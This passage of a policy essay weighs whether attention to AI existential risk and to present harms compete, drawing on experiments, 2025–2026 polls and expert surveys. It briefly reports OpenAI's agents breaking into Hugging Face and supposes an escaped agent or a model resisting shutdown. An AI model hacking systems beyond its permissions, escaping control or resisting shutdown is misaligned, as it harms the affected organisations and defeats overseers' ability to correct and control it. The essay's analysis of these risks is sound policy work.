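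*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the several causal steps that the distraction argument needs. One version holds that talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from current harms. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear, and more investment would not necessarily make people ignore bias or fraud. The paper gives more weight to another version, in which technology executives use their prominence to resist regulation and promote self-regulation. That could delay rules on every kind of harm, including catastrophe.

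*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how such narratives affect individuals. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much impact it would have.

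The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make people think it less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people think it more capable of that too. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was in the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The fall was just short of statistical significance after correcting for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from that experiment's published figures suggests that its results rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

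This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is less informative about a shared agenda, because participants rated each risk separately and could score them all highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget cannot prioritize everything. Participants also answered straight after reading, and nobody knows whether years of such coverage would have the same effect. The samples came from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and were balanced by sex and ideology but not randomly drawn from the public.

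Institutions might be distracted even if individuals are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

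Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, has since said he was wrong about both individuals and advocacy coalitions. He pointed out that since Biden's 2023 order, people working on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The best evidence against his revised view is that the EU's final code dropped discrimination from its list of mandatory risks, which happened after he wrote this in 2025.

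### Whether present harms distract from catastrophe

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is very worried about existential risk, quoted Narayanan's remarks in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He agreed that most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other. But he thought ethics concerns were "poisoning the well" for existential risk, because the Trump administration had come to associate them with the word "safety". If he is right, bundling would make the damage worse by strengthening that association. The renaming of the American institute is consistent with his account, but the administration also wanted less AI regulation in general, so it might have dropped the word anyway.

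A commenter on the same post also feared that someone who thinks bias is the real problem may draw funds and talent from alignment research, and may then be content for companies to build stronger models as long as they aren't biased. The commenter saw no such conflict in the other direction, since halting development would also give people more time to deal with bias and unemployment. A halt would help with harms from future models, but it would do little for someone whom an existing program has already rejected for a job.

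The commenter also noted that Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't show whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. No published experiment seems to have been designed to test this. Hoes and Gilardi's data could partly answer the question, since one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks too. Their article gives regression results only for the existential headlines, but the data are public, so other researchers could analyze that group's ratings.

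The closest substitute is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a test of campaign messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

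Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against catastrophe, and they concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create demand for regulation. This is the political case for bundling, but their results only partly support it. The method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages motivate them most, but not whether a parent who writes to a legislator about chatbots will also support limits on training powerful models. The legislator could satisfy that parent with a child safety law and stop there, as the pandemic reading predicts.

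### Which AI risks the public put first in 2026

The largest survey was published by Anthropic (2026), an AI company with an interest in the results. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025. Sixty-four percent were worried about job losses, 56 percent about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 percent about misinformation. Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". They most wanted the government to act on privacy and child safety.

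People can also think a catastrophe is likely without making it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other problems higher, as we would expect from the pandemic reading.

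These surveys came before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had reported that 41 percent were concerned about technology ending the human race and 84 percent about misinformation. The two polls can't show how much the summer's attacks changed opinion, because YouGov asked about technology in general rather than AI, and about actual extinction rather than a threat to survival.

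In another September poll, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could rate both goals highly in that poll. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two risks, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents.

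The public's priorities therefore resemble those of governments. Both rank misuse above loss of control, and child safety has strong support. It is harder to tell how the public ranks discrimination, because these polls barely cover it. Opinion could also shift quickly if an escaped AI agent killed someone, since loss of control would then have victims too.

### How AI differs from hurricanes and attacks

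The analogy with emergency management is weaker than the break-even model suggests, because AI harms often have the same source. A hurricane and a bombing can cause similar damage but have unrelated causes, whereas a single AI model can write fraudulent emails, give biased advice and help with a cyberattack. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. For nearly all the risks, they assigned developers of general-purpose models a high or primary share of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues pointed out that measures applied to the model itself, such as alignment techniques and output filters, could reduce many risks at once.

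This suggests more overlap in prevention than GAO found for terrorism and natural disasters. But harms from the same developer's AI may still need different remedies. A company can stop its chatbot from insulting people without learning whether the model would resist being shut down. A company's safety staff also have limited time, so harms may compete for a company's budget instead of a government's.

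Small harms can also make large ones more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI systems may worsen other existential risks. For example, a country flooded with false information might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If so, some work on everyday harms would also help prevent catastrophe. The paper describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate their size, so it doesn't show whether they would raise the overlap to 17 percent.

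Another difference is that companies and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the research on AI safety, whereas Congress paid for nearly all of the homeland security grants and the Stockpile. A foundation can fill a gap that a government leaves, which makes dilution less dangerous, but it cannot order a company to stop training a model. Companies also have reason to underinvest. Saeri and colleagues noted that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Private donors can also decide what a public agenda contains by paying for the experts who advise on it, so their money could make capture more likely.

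Regulation doesn't have a fixed budget either. A legislature that bans nudification apps can still require tests for dangerous capabilities. Legislators' time, the number of qualified officials, and how much new law companies will accept before they fight it do limit regulation. A bill that covers too much may fail altogether, as supporters of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act have found since 2023. But more attention to one harm doesn't have to mean an equal loss of attention to another. The model fits a safety institute with a fixed staff much better than it fits a legislature.

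The last difference is that AI catastrophe has no agreed frequency. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent over five years if companies and governments made no extra effort, and at 12 percent if they took practical precautions. Forecasting tournaments have given figures between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Much of the gap comes from definitions. The tournaments' catastrophes were far larger, with 800 million deaths in one case, while Saeri's experts could count one that killed a million people or caused $100 billion in damage, as a very bad hurricane can. Individual researchers' estimates also vary. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10 percent, Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

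Hurricane planners can use a long record of storms to settle such disputes. Counterterrorism officials had no such record, and in this respect AI catastrophe is closer to terrorism. In the earlier example of an office dividing $60 million, a tenfold change in one probability reversed the best split, and estimates for AI differ by more than a factor of ten. Someone who accepts the experts' figures could therefore conclude that almost any current AI budget neglects catastrophe, while someone who accepts the tournaments' figures could conclude that the same budget already spends too much on it.
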